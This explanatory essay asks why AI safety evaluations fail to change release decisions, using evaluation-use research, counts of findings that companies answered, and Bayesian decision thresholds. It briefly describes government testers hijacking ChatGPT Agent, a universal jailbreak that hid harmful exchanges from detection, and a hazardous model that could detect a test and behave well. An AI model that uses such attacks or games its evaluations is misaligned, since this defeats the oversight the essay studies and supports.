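# Why AI evaluations delivered on time can still go unused

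## From a delivered report to a changed decision

An evaluation of an AI model is a structured test of what the model can do or how safely it behaves. Companies evaluate their own models, and government institutes, non-profits and university groups evaluate them from outside. The results go to decision-makers, such as an executive planning a release, a board, a regulator or a minister. Even a sound evaluation that reaches the right person before the decision may not change it.

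Suppose a company plans to release a new model on a Tuesday. Eight days before, an outside evaluator sends its report to the executive who will approve the release. The evaluator asked the model 50 times for help breaking into an office network, using a known trick to get around its refusals. The model gave usable help 14 times, compared with 3 for its predecessor. The executive reads the report that afternoon, forwards it to two colleagues and thanks the evaluator. On Tuesday, the company releases the model with its safeguards unchanged.

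Several explanations fit. The executive may have read 14 out of 50 as a good score. She may have understood the number and doubted that real attackers would use the trick. She may have believed all of it and thought a rival's launch that week mattered more. Or she may have assumed that one of the two colleagues would deal with it, while each colleague assumed the other would. Sending the report a week earlier would probably not have helped in any of these cases.

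### What the tests are and whom they serve

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as whether it can write working attack code. A safety evaluation measures how it behaves, including whether its safeguards hold when someone tries to get round them. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute), describes the main methods. Automated question sets are quick and broad. Agent tasks give the model tools and a job with many steps, such as finding a "flag" that testers have hidden in a target computer system. In expert red teaming, specialists probe the model by hand. Human uplift studies compare people who have the AI system with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search. These studies come closest to measuring what a decision-maker wants to know, but they are slow and hard to design.

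The institute expects the results to help companies judge whether their safeguards are sufficient, governments follow emerging risks and choose policies, and the public check what companies claim. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly says that outside assessments can confirm a company's safety claims, add independence and supply missing expertise. Testers often specialise, and *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists SecureBio for biological risks, METR for sabotage and the automation of AI research, and Apollo Research for deceptive behaviour. Outsiders do not always see the full result, because an evaluator may publish independently after the company has reviewed and possibly redacted the text, or the company may publish its own summary instead.

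A finding can inform decisions about whether to release a model, which safeguards to add, who gets access, and what the law should require, but it is often unclear which results should lead to which decisions. The AI Security Institute wants to set capability thresholds, which are specific abilities that should trigger protective action, and to define in advance which test results count as crossing them. Companies similarly publish safety frameworks, which are policies on which results should lead to which safeguards or delays. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that these frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and clear decision authority. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed standard for reporting evaluations, would have evaluators state which decisions their results inform and which outcomes should lead to a halted release, a new safeguard,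 a redesign or closer monitoring. In the invented case nobody had done this, so the executive had a result of 14 out of 50 but no earlier agreement about what number would be too high.

### Five steps from delivery to action

A finding changes a decision only if the decision-maker receives it, understands it, believes it, weighs it against other aims, and acts on it.

To change a decision, a finding must reach someone at the company who can act on it, and it must concern what that person is deciding. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), a commentary on the release of an OpenAI model, points out that the AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration. A finding about an earlier version can arrive on time and still not apply to the version being released.

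Readers can misunderstand even simple numbers. An executive may take 14 successful attempts out of 50, or 28 per cent, to mean that the model mostly refuses, and overlook that an attacker can ask again. If each try is independent, the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds is 1 − 0.72¹⁰, or about 96 per cent. For the predecessor, with 3 successes out of 50, it is about 46 per cent.

Belief here means the decision-maker's estimate of the risk after reading the finding. She can understand the whole report and still not change her estimate, because she thinks the test was unrealistic or the tester careless. Some doubt is reasonable, since the AI Security Institute itself considers the science too young for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe.

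When the decision-maker weighs the finding, she also considers everything else she cares about. Whether the finding changes her decision depends on her decision threshold, the probability of harm above which she would choose differently. Suppose she had put the chance that the release would contribute to a serious break-in at 2 per cent, and the report raises her estimate to 5 per cent. If she would hold the model back only above 10 per cent, she still releases it, even though she believes the finding and now thinks the risk is higher.

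Acting needs authority, time and people. The executive may want a new filter and have no engineer free to build it before Tuesday.

Each step depends on the ones before it, but people do not always take them in order. Someone who has already promised a launch date may find it easier to doubt the test, so that weighing its result against other concerns affects whether they believe it.

The political scientists Jack Knott and Aaron Wildavsky set out a forerunner of this chain, a scale of knowledge use, in *If Dissemination Is the Solution, What Is the Problem?* (1980). Later researchers often call it a ladder, and *Knowledge in process?*, an article on epidemiology and local health policy, gives it seven stages. These stages correspond roughly to the five steps as follows.

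| Stage on the ladder | What happens | Step in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Reception | The results reach the people concerned | Receive |
| Cognition | They read and understand the results | Understand |
| Reference | The results change how they think | Believe, roughly |
| Effort | Someone tries to get the results into policy, even without success | Weigh, in part |
| Adoption | The results influence policy | Act |
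| Implementation | The policy becomes practice | Act |
| Impact | The practice succeeds | Beyond the chain |

The ladder fits AI evaluations least well in its middle stages, because it has no separate place for a reader who understands a result but thinks it is wrong. That position is common among people looking at a new kind of AI test. Higher stages on the ladder also count as better, which suits research whose conclusions deserve adoption more than it suits evaluations, since a decision-maker who stops at belief or at weighing may have stopped for a good reason.

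### What counts as use

Complaints about unused evaluations are much older than AI. In *The Historical Development of Evaluation Use*, Alkin and King (2016) mention a nineteenth-century survey that tested Boston school pupils and ended after two years because nobody used the results. In the 1960s the US Congress required evaluations of new social and education programmes. The reports met the legal requirement, but the people with power over the programmes generally ignored them.

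Researchers who studied this in the 1970s soon found the distinction between "used" and "unused" too crude. Robert Rich, who studied US federal officials, separated instrumental use, where an official could document how research had entered a specific decision, from conceptual use, where it influenced the official's thinking without leading to any identifiable action. An AI company makes instrumental use of a finding when its engineers block an attack that an outside tester has reported. A minister makes conceptual use of test results when she concludes from them that AI-assisted hacking needs attention in this parliament rather than the next, even if she takes no immediate action. Carol Weiss, who thought conceptual use was more common, called it enlightenment. She later described how information builds up gradually in large institutions until no one can say which report made the difference.

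Karin Knorr added symbolic use, which takes two forms. Officials may announce an evaluation to signal that they are dealing with a problem while they postpone the real remedy. For example, a ministry might announce a testing programme for AI-assisted fraud and quietly shelve the rule it had drafted. More often, according to Knorr, officials publicly cite findings to support a decision they made for other reasons. A company does the same when it sets a launch date, then receives a reassuring outside report and quotes it in the launch announcement.

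The borders between instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use are not sharp, and a decision-maker can use the same paragraph of a report in two of these ways in one afternoon. Donald Pelz observed that evidence has an instrumental use if it persuades her to switch options, and a conceptual use if it strengthens her belief in an option she has already adopted. If she then uses it to justify herself to a committee, the use becomes symbolic.

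How often evaluations appear to be used depends on what counts as use. Weiss and another evaluation researcher, Michael Patton, argued about this in 1987. Weiss looked for cases where the evaluation was the only or overriding basis for a decision, while Patton accepted weaker influence. Marvin Alkin attributed much of the disagreement to their different experience. Weiss had studied evaluations for large agencies and Congress, where many parties were involved and the stakes were high. Patton had mostly worked with small local programmes, where a few people could make modest changes. If the same pattern holds for AI, findings should influence small repairs, such as patching a filter, more visibly than decisions about whether to release a model.

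A workable middle definition of uptake is any change in a decision, or in the thinking behind it, that someone can trace to a finding. This includes instrumental use, which changes the decision, and conceptual use, which changes the thinking, but not symbolic use, in which the company quotes the report without changing either. It also excludes effects that come from the testing process rather than from a finding, which Patton called process use. For example, a team that learns how outsiders will test its safeguard may notice a weakness and fix it before the test begins.

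### Why lateness gets the blame

When an evaluation changes nothing, people tend to suspect that it came too late. Lateness is easier to establish than disbelief because reports and releases are dated, and it is a fairly comfortable explanation because a scheduling fault causes little embarrassment. It is also often correct. The AI Security Institute calls rigorous testing on tight timelines, particularly before release, a key challenge. Its lightest automated tests need one to two weeks from start to report, and its most thorough assessments can take several weeks for testing alone, so a company that shortens the testing window can delay the best evidence until after launch.

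Research on policy-making has long treated timing as one obstacle among several. *National policy-makers speak out*, a study of health policy, cites a systematic review that found the most common barriers to using research were a lack of personal contact, poor timeliness or relevance, mutual mistrust, and struggles over power and budgets. Weiss's 1979 article *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, as summarised by AcaWiki, sets out conditions that must all hold for research to be used directly. Among them, the findings must arrive while decision-makers are "wrestling with the issues", be clear and well supported, be understood by the reader, and not conflict with strong political interests. *Current Empirical Research on Evaluation Utilization*, a review of studies from 1971 to 1985, sorts the influences on use into features of the evaluation and features of the setting where decisions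 are made. Speed is a feature of the evaluation, so delivering faster doesn't change problems in the setting, such as a rival's launch date or a missing engineer.

One AI deployment comes close to showing what happens when evaluations arrive on time. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) follows a firm whose evaluation programme delivered findings on its AI agent every fortnight for five months. In that time, the firm changed the live system three times. The paper assumes that an evaluation is valuable only if it leads to a repair that would not have happened without it, and interprets the record as a sign that the firm was shorter of capacity to make repairs than of information. The evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from one firm, and a firm that saved up its fixes and released them together would produce the same pattern.

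A much larger survey points to the opposite conclusion. *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization* (Landry, Amara and Lamari, 2001) used a six-stage version of Knott and Wildavsky's scale to ask 1,129 Canadian social scientists what had become of their work. The main barrier was the first step, passing results on at all. If that held for AI evaluations, delivery would deserve most of the attention after all.

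The survey's finding may not apply to AI evaluations. Academic research often has no reader waiting for it, and Landry and colleagues explain that Canadian funders reimbursed the cost of reaching other scholars more readily than the cost of reaching practitioners. An evaluator who has agreed to test a model before release has a recipient from the start. The survey also relied on researchers' own answers, and researchers know whether they sent a report much better than they know what its readers did with it.

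### Neglect and considered rejection

The model in the invented case ships unchanged whether the cause is neglect or considered rejection, but the two deserve different verdicts. Neglect means that nobody with authority judged the finding, because the executive misread the number or the report got lost between two colleagues. Considered rejection means that a decision-maker understood the finding, decided how far to believe it, weighed it against her other aims and chose not to act, for reasons she could give.

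Rejecting a finding after considering it can be the right response. The AI Security Institute advises against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone, so an executive who has only such a result may sensibly ask for a deeper test before she cancels anything. The company may have already found the same flaw and fixed it in the version it is about to ship. Or the obvious fix may block too much legitimate work, if a filter that stops the trick would also stop security staff from using the model to defend networks. Even skipping a finding without discussion can be defensible when findings arrive every fortnight, provided someone has decided beforehand which ones a senior person needs to read.

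A considered rejection can also be wrong. An executive may weigh a finding carefully and still set her threshold for acting on it too high, particularly if her company keeps the revenue and other people bear the harm. Other rejections only look considered. An executive who has promised a launch date can usually produce objections to a test, and a few of them may be good. It helps to ask whether any result, such as 30 out of 50 or even 45, would have changed her mind, because if none would have, she was not weighing the evidence.

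Outsiders can rarely tell which of the two has happened, partly because companies don't have to answer the bodies that test their models or, as Transformer notes, even listen to them. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), a Belfer Center paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, found no specific and proportionate public response to 154 of 179 significant-risk findings. Those 154 could include findings that companies neglected, refused to act on for a reason, or fixed without saying so. A short, dated note would show which. The executive could have written on the Monday that she had read the result, expected the company's account monitoring to catch such users, and would reconsider at 25 out of 50.

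## How often findings are followed by action

The figure of 154 unanswered findings out of 179 comes from a Belfer Center study published in November 2026. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler asked whether AI companies act on the risks that outsiders find. They gathered 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had issued between March 2023 and August 2026. They broke the reports into 1,120 distinct findings and searched public documents for signs that companies or policymakers had responded.

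### How the Belfer Center study counted

Most of the 1,120 findings gave companies nothing to respond to. The researchers classed 211 findings (19 per cent) as adverse, meaning that they were empirical results about an identifiable model or developer and pointed to a credible safety hazard, as judged by developers' own published safety frameworks. This definition excluded tests that found nothing alarming and results about "leading chatbots" that named none of them. Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 also met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

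They then looked for a company response to each of the 179 findings. A response counted only if the company had adopted a mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. The mitigation had to be specific and proportionate to the risk, and the company had to have documented it publicly and explicitly credited the finding. Only 25 findings, or 14 per cent, met all these criteria.

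Suppose the company in the invented case retrains its filter three weeks after launch, and the attack now works in 1 of 50 tries instead of 14. The finding still counts as unanswered if the release notes mention only "improved robustness", because they identify neither the attack nor the evaluator. It would count as answered if the notes explained that the company retrained the filter against this attack after the evaluator reported it.

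The researchers found documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19 per cent. Only one of those cases involved binding action.

### Repairs after government tests

OpenAI's September 2025 post, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*, describes a repair that fits the rule. CAISI was the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body in the Commerce Department. By November 2026, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a browser and other software on the user's behalf, and combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent. The attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using in that session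 and pose as the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

Anthropic published a similar account in the same month, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. Government testers had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across many different requests. It disguised harmful exchanges so that Anthropic's detection systems missed them. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack rather than just the one method.

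In both cases the testers could contact the engineers directly, and the finding was an attack that engineers could rerun to check whether it still worked, which left little doubt about the result. Both companies changed a safeguard or a product, and neither account describes a cancelled release. This fits Marvin Alkin's explanation of why small repairs are easier to trace to an evaluation than large decisions. Both posts come from the companies, which are more likely to publicise a fast repair than a slow one.

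### Why the public record misses so much

Companies have ordinary reasons to fix a problem without crediting whoever reported it. Describing a repaired safeguard in detail can help the next attacker, and an engineer with several reports of the same weakness may not want to work out which came first. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for stricter outside assessment, notes that even when system cards, the documents developers publish about their models, mention third-party evaluators, they often do so only in general terms and give little detail about the evaluators' methods.

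Unannounced fixes could make the share of findings that companies acted on much higher. If companies silently fixed a quarter of the 154 findings, they acted on about 35 per cent of the 179. If they silently fixed half, the figure is 57 per cent. Nobody outside the companies knows which assumption is closer. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, also relied on public documents. It says that it probably underestimates what companies do, and suggests surveys and interviews to find practices that companies don't publish.

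The coding rule also counts a reasoned refusal as no response, even when the company publishes its reasons. Some refusals are probably sound. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get little time and limited access to the model and information, which can make their results less reliable. The rule also excludes conceptual use unless it leads to a mitigation that the company announces.

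A more basic problem is that the study included findings whether or not they had been delivered, so some probably never reached a person who could act on them. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists eleven reports from September 2024 to November 2025, and METR marks three of them, on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, "No company involvement". The one on DeepSeek-R1 is dated 5 March 2025, about six weeks after the model's release. DeepSeek's staff could have read it, but it came too late for the launch decision and METR had no agreed recipient. If a third of the 179 findings never arrived, and none of those got a public response, companies publicly responded to about 21 per cent of the rest.

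Because of confidentiality terms, the public record probably over-represents findings that come too late to affect a model's launch. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the Future of Life Institute records that outside testers worked under a non-disclosure agreement before release and needed approval to publish. After release, evaluators testing the deployed model independently could publish without approval. METR was still able to publish its full report on GPT-5.

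Some developers publish so little about safety that outsiders could rarely see whether they had acted on a finding. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match a published safety result to only 31 models, nine of which had the result available by launch, and it found no safety disclosure for 813. The companies may have tested those 813 models privately, and may have fixed the problems they found.

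Much testing in the West is also out of view. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study of 75 system cards, identified who ran 519 evaluations and found that 68 per cent were internal. A count of outside findings therefore leaves out most of the testing that companies report. Governments also withhold a good deal. Carvao reports in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* that the US center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Britain's AI Security Institute tested models for about two years before publishing its first analysis of trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

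It is hard to say whether companies act more or less often on findings that stay private. Private testers may have closer contact with the staff who can fix problems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), for example, describes METR's pilot "embedded" assessments, in which relevant employees at the developer received the full private findings before publication. But a company that ignores a confidential finding faces no public criticism for it.

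The count could make companies look more responsive than they are. A company may credit an outside evaluator for a change it had already planned, because doing so is easy and looks good. Some of the 25 answered findings could be such cases, and the researchers could not see the internal plans that would reveal them. An announced safeguard also may not work. The count could also make companies look less responsive than they are, because a finding published in August 2026 had at most about three and a half months to draw a response before the study appeared.

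The 86 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of how often companies ignore findings, and it doesn't measure whether executives believed them. Casper and his co-authors conclude more narrowly that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways outsiders can attribute and verify. That conclusion holds even if developers made many repairs quietly, because evaluators, customers and legislators cannot check a repair that nobody has described.

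### When researchers asked the recipients

Public documents cannot replace interviews with the people involved in an evaluation. In the 1970s Michael Patton and a group of students followed up 20 evaluations of US federal health programmes, interviewing project officers, decision-makers and evaluators for each one (Patton, 2008, *Intended Uses of Findings*). Earlier writing on the use of evaluations was so gloomy that the team expected trouble finding even one that had significantly affected a programme.

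The team asked an open question about impact, which could include effects on operations, planning, funding, policy or simply how people thought about the programme. Among those who answered, 78 per cent of decision-makers and 90 per cent of evaluators reported an impact on the programme. When asked about wider effects, such as on legislation or general thinking, 80 per cent of decision-makers and 70 per cent of evaluators reported some.

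None of the 20 evaluations had led directly and immediately to a major decision. The clearest case of influence was a pilot programme whose administrator had hoped for good results but got bad ones. The agency ended the programme, and the administrator thought the evaluation had carried "about a third of the weight of the total decision". Politics, earlier impressions and competing commitments also influenced the decision. Another official, with 29 years in the federal government, said an evaluation had partly confirmed what he was already observing, though things were worse than he had thought. His office later gradually changed how it chose what to work on, but he couldn't identify when the evaluation had made a difference.

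A third respondent said that staff close to a programme had started making changes before the findings came out, because they already knew what was wrong. The report then confirmed their view. Under the Belfer Center's rule, these changes would count as a response only if the agency had publicly credited the evaluation, and under a strict causal test they might not count at all. Yet the people involved mostly considered such evaluations worthwhile, because they reduced uncertainty or helped restart a stalled change.

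OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) similarly describes outside testing of its models as additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards. When an evaluation makes an executive more confident in a decision she has nearly made, there is no mitigation for a researcher to find.

Patton's 78 per cent and the Belfer Center's 14 per cent differ largely because the studies counted different things. Patton asked about whole evaluations, and any one of a report's findings can give it an impact. If a report contains five findings and each independently has a one-in-four chance of affecting something, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76 per cent. Patton also let participants decide what impact meant. People who have paid for a study, or spent a year on it, have some reason to believe that it mattered, and the evaluators gave the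 more favourable answer on the programme question. The interviews therefore probably overstate use, while public documents tend to understate it.

Patton reports a later survey, Shea (1991), which followed up 332 Canadian programme evaluations and found instrumental use in 55 per cent and conceptual use in 65 per cent. Instrumental use was higher when evaluators had identified particular decision-makers who would take responsibility for using the results, and when they had spent more hours with programme staff. Those figures again describe programmes whose managers were fairly close to the evaluators, whereas an academic group testing a company's chatbot often isn't close to the company's managers.

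### Where timing ranked

Patton's study was one of 65 that Bradley Cousins and Kenneth Leithwood assembled in *Current Empirical Research on Evaluation Utilization*. The studies covered education, mental health and social services. Thirty-five examined past evaluations, mostly through surveys that relied on people's memories. Nine followed evaluations over time. The other 21 were simulations, in which volunteers typically read an invented report and rated it.

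Cousins and Leithwood sorted the influences on use into twelve factors. For each factor, they counted every reported test of whether it was associated with some measure of use, then multiplied the share of tests that found a link by the number of studies. The table gives this index and the share, calculated from their counts. A link can be positive or negative. Competing information, for example, was mostly associated with less use.

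| Rank | Factor | Studies | Tests that found a link | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quality of the evaluation | 27 | 76% | 20.5 |
| 2 | Type and importance of the decision | 24 | 68% | 16.4 |
| 3 | The findings, chiefly whether users expected them | 19 | 78% | 14.8 |
| 4 | Users' commitment or openness to evaluation | 15 | 94% | 14.1 |
| 5 | Relevance to users' needs | 18 | 73% | 13.2 |
| 6 | Competing information | 14 | 90% | 12.6 |
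| 7 | Political climate | 10 | 100% | 10.0 |
| 8 | Quality of communication | 21 | 37% | 7.7 |
| 9 | Users' need for information | 12 | 61% | 7.3 |
| 10 | Users' personal characteristics | 23 | 31% | 7.1 |
| 11 | Credibility | 17 | 40% | 6.8 |
| 12 | Timeliness | 8 | 64% | 5.1 |

Timeliness came last, but factors that more researchers studied can score higher on the index. Only eight studies examined timeliness, so its highest possible score was 8, which would have ranked it eighth. It also ranks eighth by the share of tests that found a link. Seven of the eight studies found that timely results were used more. In the exception, Patton's, lateness made little difference. Cousins and Leithwood listed timeliness among the factors about which researchers knew relatively little.

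The other rankings also call for caution. Quality ranks first partly because so many researchers studied it, and their results conflict. Three studies found that more sophisticated methods reduced use and five found that they increased it, with two studies counted in both groups because they measured sophistication in several ways. Political climate has a perfect score, but that may be inflated because researchers who write narrative case studies often leave out influences that turned out not to matter. The index also measures only how often a link appeared, not how strong it was.

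Results were more consistent for users' attitudes and existing beliefs. Nearly every test of commitment or openness found a link to use of the findings, and most studies of the findings' content showed that people used results more when they matched expectations. When results did not match, users tended to ignore them and rely on other information. Personal observation had a strong influence, as when school principals trusted what they had seen in classrooms over an evaluator's report. These studies don't show that a late report would have done as well, but they suggest that readers often set aside even a prompt report when it conflicts with what they believe.

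It is uncertain how far this carries over to AI. Teachers and clinic managers were not racing a rival to launch a product, and most of them could see the programme being evaluated for themselves. Where studies found a difference between internal and external evaluations, the internal ones were more useful, though about as many studies found no difference. That comparison has an obvious parallel in companies that run most of their own tests.

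Some of the simulations measured use by whether readers agreed with the evaluator's recommendations. Cousins and Leithwood objected that this assumes the evaluator is the best judge and that anyone who disagrees has failed to use the report. The Belfer Center study partly shares this weakness.

Cousins and Leithwood advised evaluators to involve users in planning and carrying out evaluations. They expected this to make results more relevant and credible, and less likely to arrive late, since an evaluator who plans with the decision-maker learns early when the decision is due. They acknowledged that users might take control of the process and make the evaluator less objective. That risk is greater for a third-party evaluator of AI, because a company that helps design the test can steer it away from its model's weaknesses.

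## How trust in a test determines whether it can change a decision

Readers who set aside a report that conflicts with their beliefs, as many did in those older studies, may be reasoning soundly. Someone with good grounds for a belief shouldn't revise it much because of a test she doubts. A short calculation shows how much she should revise it and whether that is enough to change what she does.

### The point at which delay pays

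Suppose an executive can release a model now or delay it. She believes the model is hazardous with probability p. A hazardous model would cause a loss of L, and delay would cost C. Assume that delay prevents the whole loss. Her expected loss is p × L if she releases, and her certain loss is C if she delays. She should therefore delay when p × L exceeds C, which means when p exceeds her decision threshold, C/L. If L is $50 million and C is $10 million, the threshold is 20 per cent.

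Weather researchers have long used this rule. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies it to Aesop's shepherd boy. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 by running to the hill, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, C/L is 60/600. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 per cent, even though as many as nine in ten of his alarms might be false.

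*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives a similar rule for releasing AI models, but counts the cost of delay only when the model was safe. With the same losses, the threshold is then 17 per cent. The assumption that delay prevents the whole loss matters more. If delay would prevent only half of it, perhaps because engineers might not find the fault, the threshold doubles from 20 to 40 per cent.

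### From a flag to a belief

Suppose the executive starts with a 5 per cent chance that the model is hazardous. A test that flags 80 per cent of hazardous models and 10 per cent of safe ones flags hers. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, raises her estimate to about 30 per cent. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 50 are hazardous, and the test flags 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 safe models, so 40 of the 135 flagged models are hazardous. Her threshold for delaying the release is 20 per cent, so she delays it.

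*The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer for doctors, gives a shorter way to do the same calculation. The odds after a test are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the result is among people with the disease than among people without it. For the AI test, the ratio is 80/10, or 8, so a flag raises the odds from 1:19 to 8:19. The executive's threshold is odds of 1:4, so she needs a likelihood ratio of at least 4.75 to reach it.

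A high detection rate is therefore not enough. If the test also flagged 60 per cent of safe models, a flag would raise her belief only from 5 per cent to about 7. Kaur makes the same objection to attack success rates, which give the detection rate but not the rate of false alarms. To measure the detection rate, testers need a model known to have the dangerous ability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their tests catch them. The detection rate may also vary with the level of danger, as it does in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a theoretical model of such testing. Someone reading an evaluation usually has to guess these rates, and her guess depends on how much she trusts the test.

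### Half trust

Now suppose the executive thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the test is uninformative, perhaps because it measures something unrelated to the hazard. If it is uninformative, it flags 30 per cent of models regardless of their risk.

This time there are 2,000 models. Half go through a working test, which flags 40 hazardous models and 95 safe ones, as before. The other half go through the uninformative test, which flags 15 hazardous models and 285 safe ones. In total, 435 models are flagged, and 55 of them are hazardous. The executive's belief that her model is hazardous rises to about 13 per cent, and she releases it.

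Half trust in the test moves her less than halfway, which would be about 17 per cent, because the flag also lowers her trust in the test. Only 135 of the 435 flags came from the working test, so her estimate of the chance that the test works falls from 50 per cent to 31. Most models are safe, and a working test seldom flags a safe model, so a flag is a small sign that something is wrong with the test.

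This example follows a model by the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*. They separate the hypothesis (here, that the model is hazardous) from a testable consequence of it (the model gives dangerous help under test conditions). A reliable instrument always reports correctly whether the consequence occurs. An unreliable one gives positive reports at random, at a fixed rate, whether or not the consequence occurs. In their terms, the 80 and 10 per cent are the shares of hazardous and safe models that show the tested behaviour. In their own numerical example, half trust does take the reader exactly halfway, because both kinds of instrument are equally likely to give a positive report.

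At least in simple experiments, people seem to let what a source says affect how much they trust it. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch found that participants at first trusted a source less when it reported something unlikely. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) cites *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) as evidence that lay people revise their belief in a claim and their trust in its source together.

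How much a flag raises the executive's belief depends on how she thinks the test might fail. If she thinks a broken test would flag only 5 per cent of models, the same flag at the same 50 per cent trust raises her belief to 23 per cent, and she delays. Her trust in the test also rises, to 73 per cent, because a broken test would probably not have flagged the model. If she thinks a broken test would flag half of all models, her belief reaches only 10 per cent. Distrust of the test therefore justifies dismissing a flag only if she expects the test to raise false alarms, and she needs to explain why she expects them.

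A randomiser also can't represent a test that is systematically wrong. Merdes and colleagues compare Bovens and Hartmann's model with one by Erik Olsson, in which a source can range from perfectly reliable to consistently lying. An AI test would resemble a lying source if hazardous models detected it and behaved well while safe models sometimes failed. A clean result should then worry the executive more. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model solves the basic problem of learning a source's reliability from its own reports.

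### What the test was worth beforehand

For a flag to change her decision, she must believe it is at least 4.75 times as likely for a hazardous model as for a safe one. If t is her trust in the test, she expects it to flag hazardous models at a rate of 0.8t + 0.3(1 − t) and safe ones at a rate of 0.1t + 0.3(1 − t). The first rate is 4.75 times the second when t is about 78 per cent. If she trusts the test less than that, a flag can't delay the release, however promptly it arrives.

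A decision-maker can work out what a test is worth to her before anyone runs it. In a 1966 article reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984), the Stanford engineer Ronald Howard showed how to calculate the monetary value of information as the difference between what a decision-maker can expect with it and what she can expect without it. Howard began with an imaginary clairvoyant who removes the uncertainty completely, because no real experiment on the same question can be worth more than that.

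Without a test, the executive releases the model and has an expected loss of 0.05 × 5, or 0.25. With a clairvoyant's advice, she would delay only the 5 per cent of models that are hazardous, for an average loss of 0.05, so the advice is worth 0.20. With a fully trusted test, she delays 13.5 per cent of the time, which adds 0.135 to her expected loss, and releases an undetected hazardous model 1 per cent of the time, which adds another 0.05. Her total expected loss is 0.185, so the test is worth 0.065, about a third as much as the clairvoyant's advice. At 50 per cent trust, a flag raises her estimate of the probability that the model is hazardous to 13 per cent, and a clean result lowers it to 3 per cent. The test is worth nothing for this decision because she releases the model in both cases.

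| Trust in the test | Belief after a flag | Belief after a clean result | Decision after a flag | Value of the test (cost of delay = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 1% | Delay | 0.065 |
| 90% | 25% | 1% | Delay | 0.036 |
| 78% | 20% | 2% | Break-even | 0 |
| 50% | 13% | 3% | Release | 0 |
| 0% | 5% | 5% | Release | 0 |

Raising the executive's trust in the test from 50 to 70 per cent takes work but does not change the release decision.

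Doctors face the same situation. According to *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a patient with typical angina has a 90 per cent probability of coronary artery disease before an exercise test, 98 per cent after an abnormal result and 76 per cent after a normal one. Most physicians would start treatment at well below 76 per cent, so neither result would change what they do. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower one, and should treat without testing above the upper one.

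If the AI test costs nothing to run and the executive trusts it fully, it can change the decision only if the executive's prior belief is between about 3 and 53 per cent. At 50 per cent trust, that range narrows to between about 8 and 31 per cent. The executive's prior belief of 5 per cent is outside the narrower range, so the test can't change the decision. A colleague with the same level of trust but a prior belief of 10 per cent would delay after a flag.

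Someone whose initial estimate of the risk is above the threshold for release needs a clean test result before she will release the model, and when the stakes are high, that result must cover many prompts. Kaur considers a regulator who starts at even odds that a model is hazardous and regards an unsafe release as a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. If a hazardous model would misbehave on one prompt in 100, and an acceptable one half as often, she needs 915 prompts without a failure. If the hazardous model would misbehave on only one prompt in 10,000, and the acceptable one still half as often, she needs about 92,000.

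### Checking the test, or adding another

Howard illustrated his theory with a company bidding for a contract, unsure of its own costs and its rivals' lowest bid. Knowing its own costs would add 1/96 to its expected profit, in the units of his example, and knowing the lowest bid would add 27/96. Knowing both would add 29/96, more than the two separate gains combined.

The half-trusted test shows the same effect more starkly. Suppose a check on reference models could settle whether the test works. Neither the check nor the test is worth anything to the executive on its own, because she would still release. Together they are worth about 0.03, because half the time she would learn that the test works and could then act on a flag. Publishing the detection rates that Kaur finds missing could therefore help the executive's decision more than delivering the result faster.

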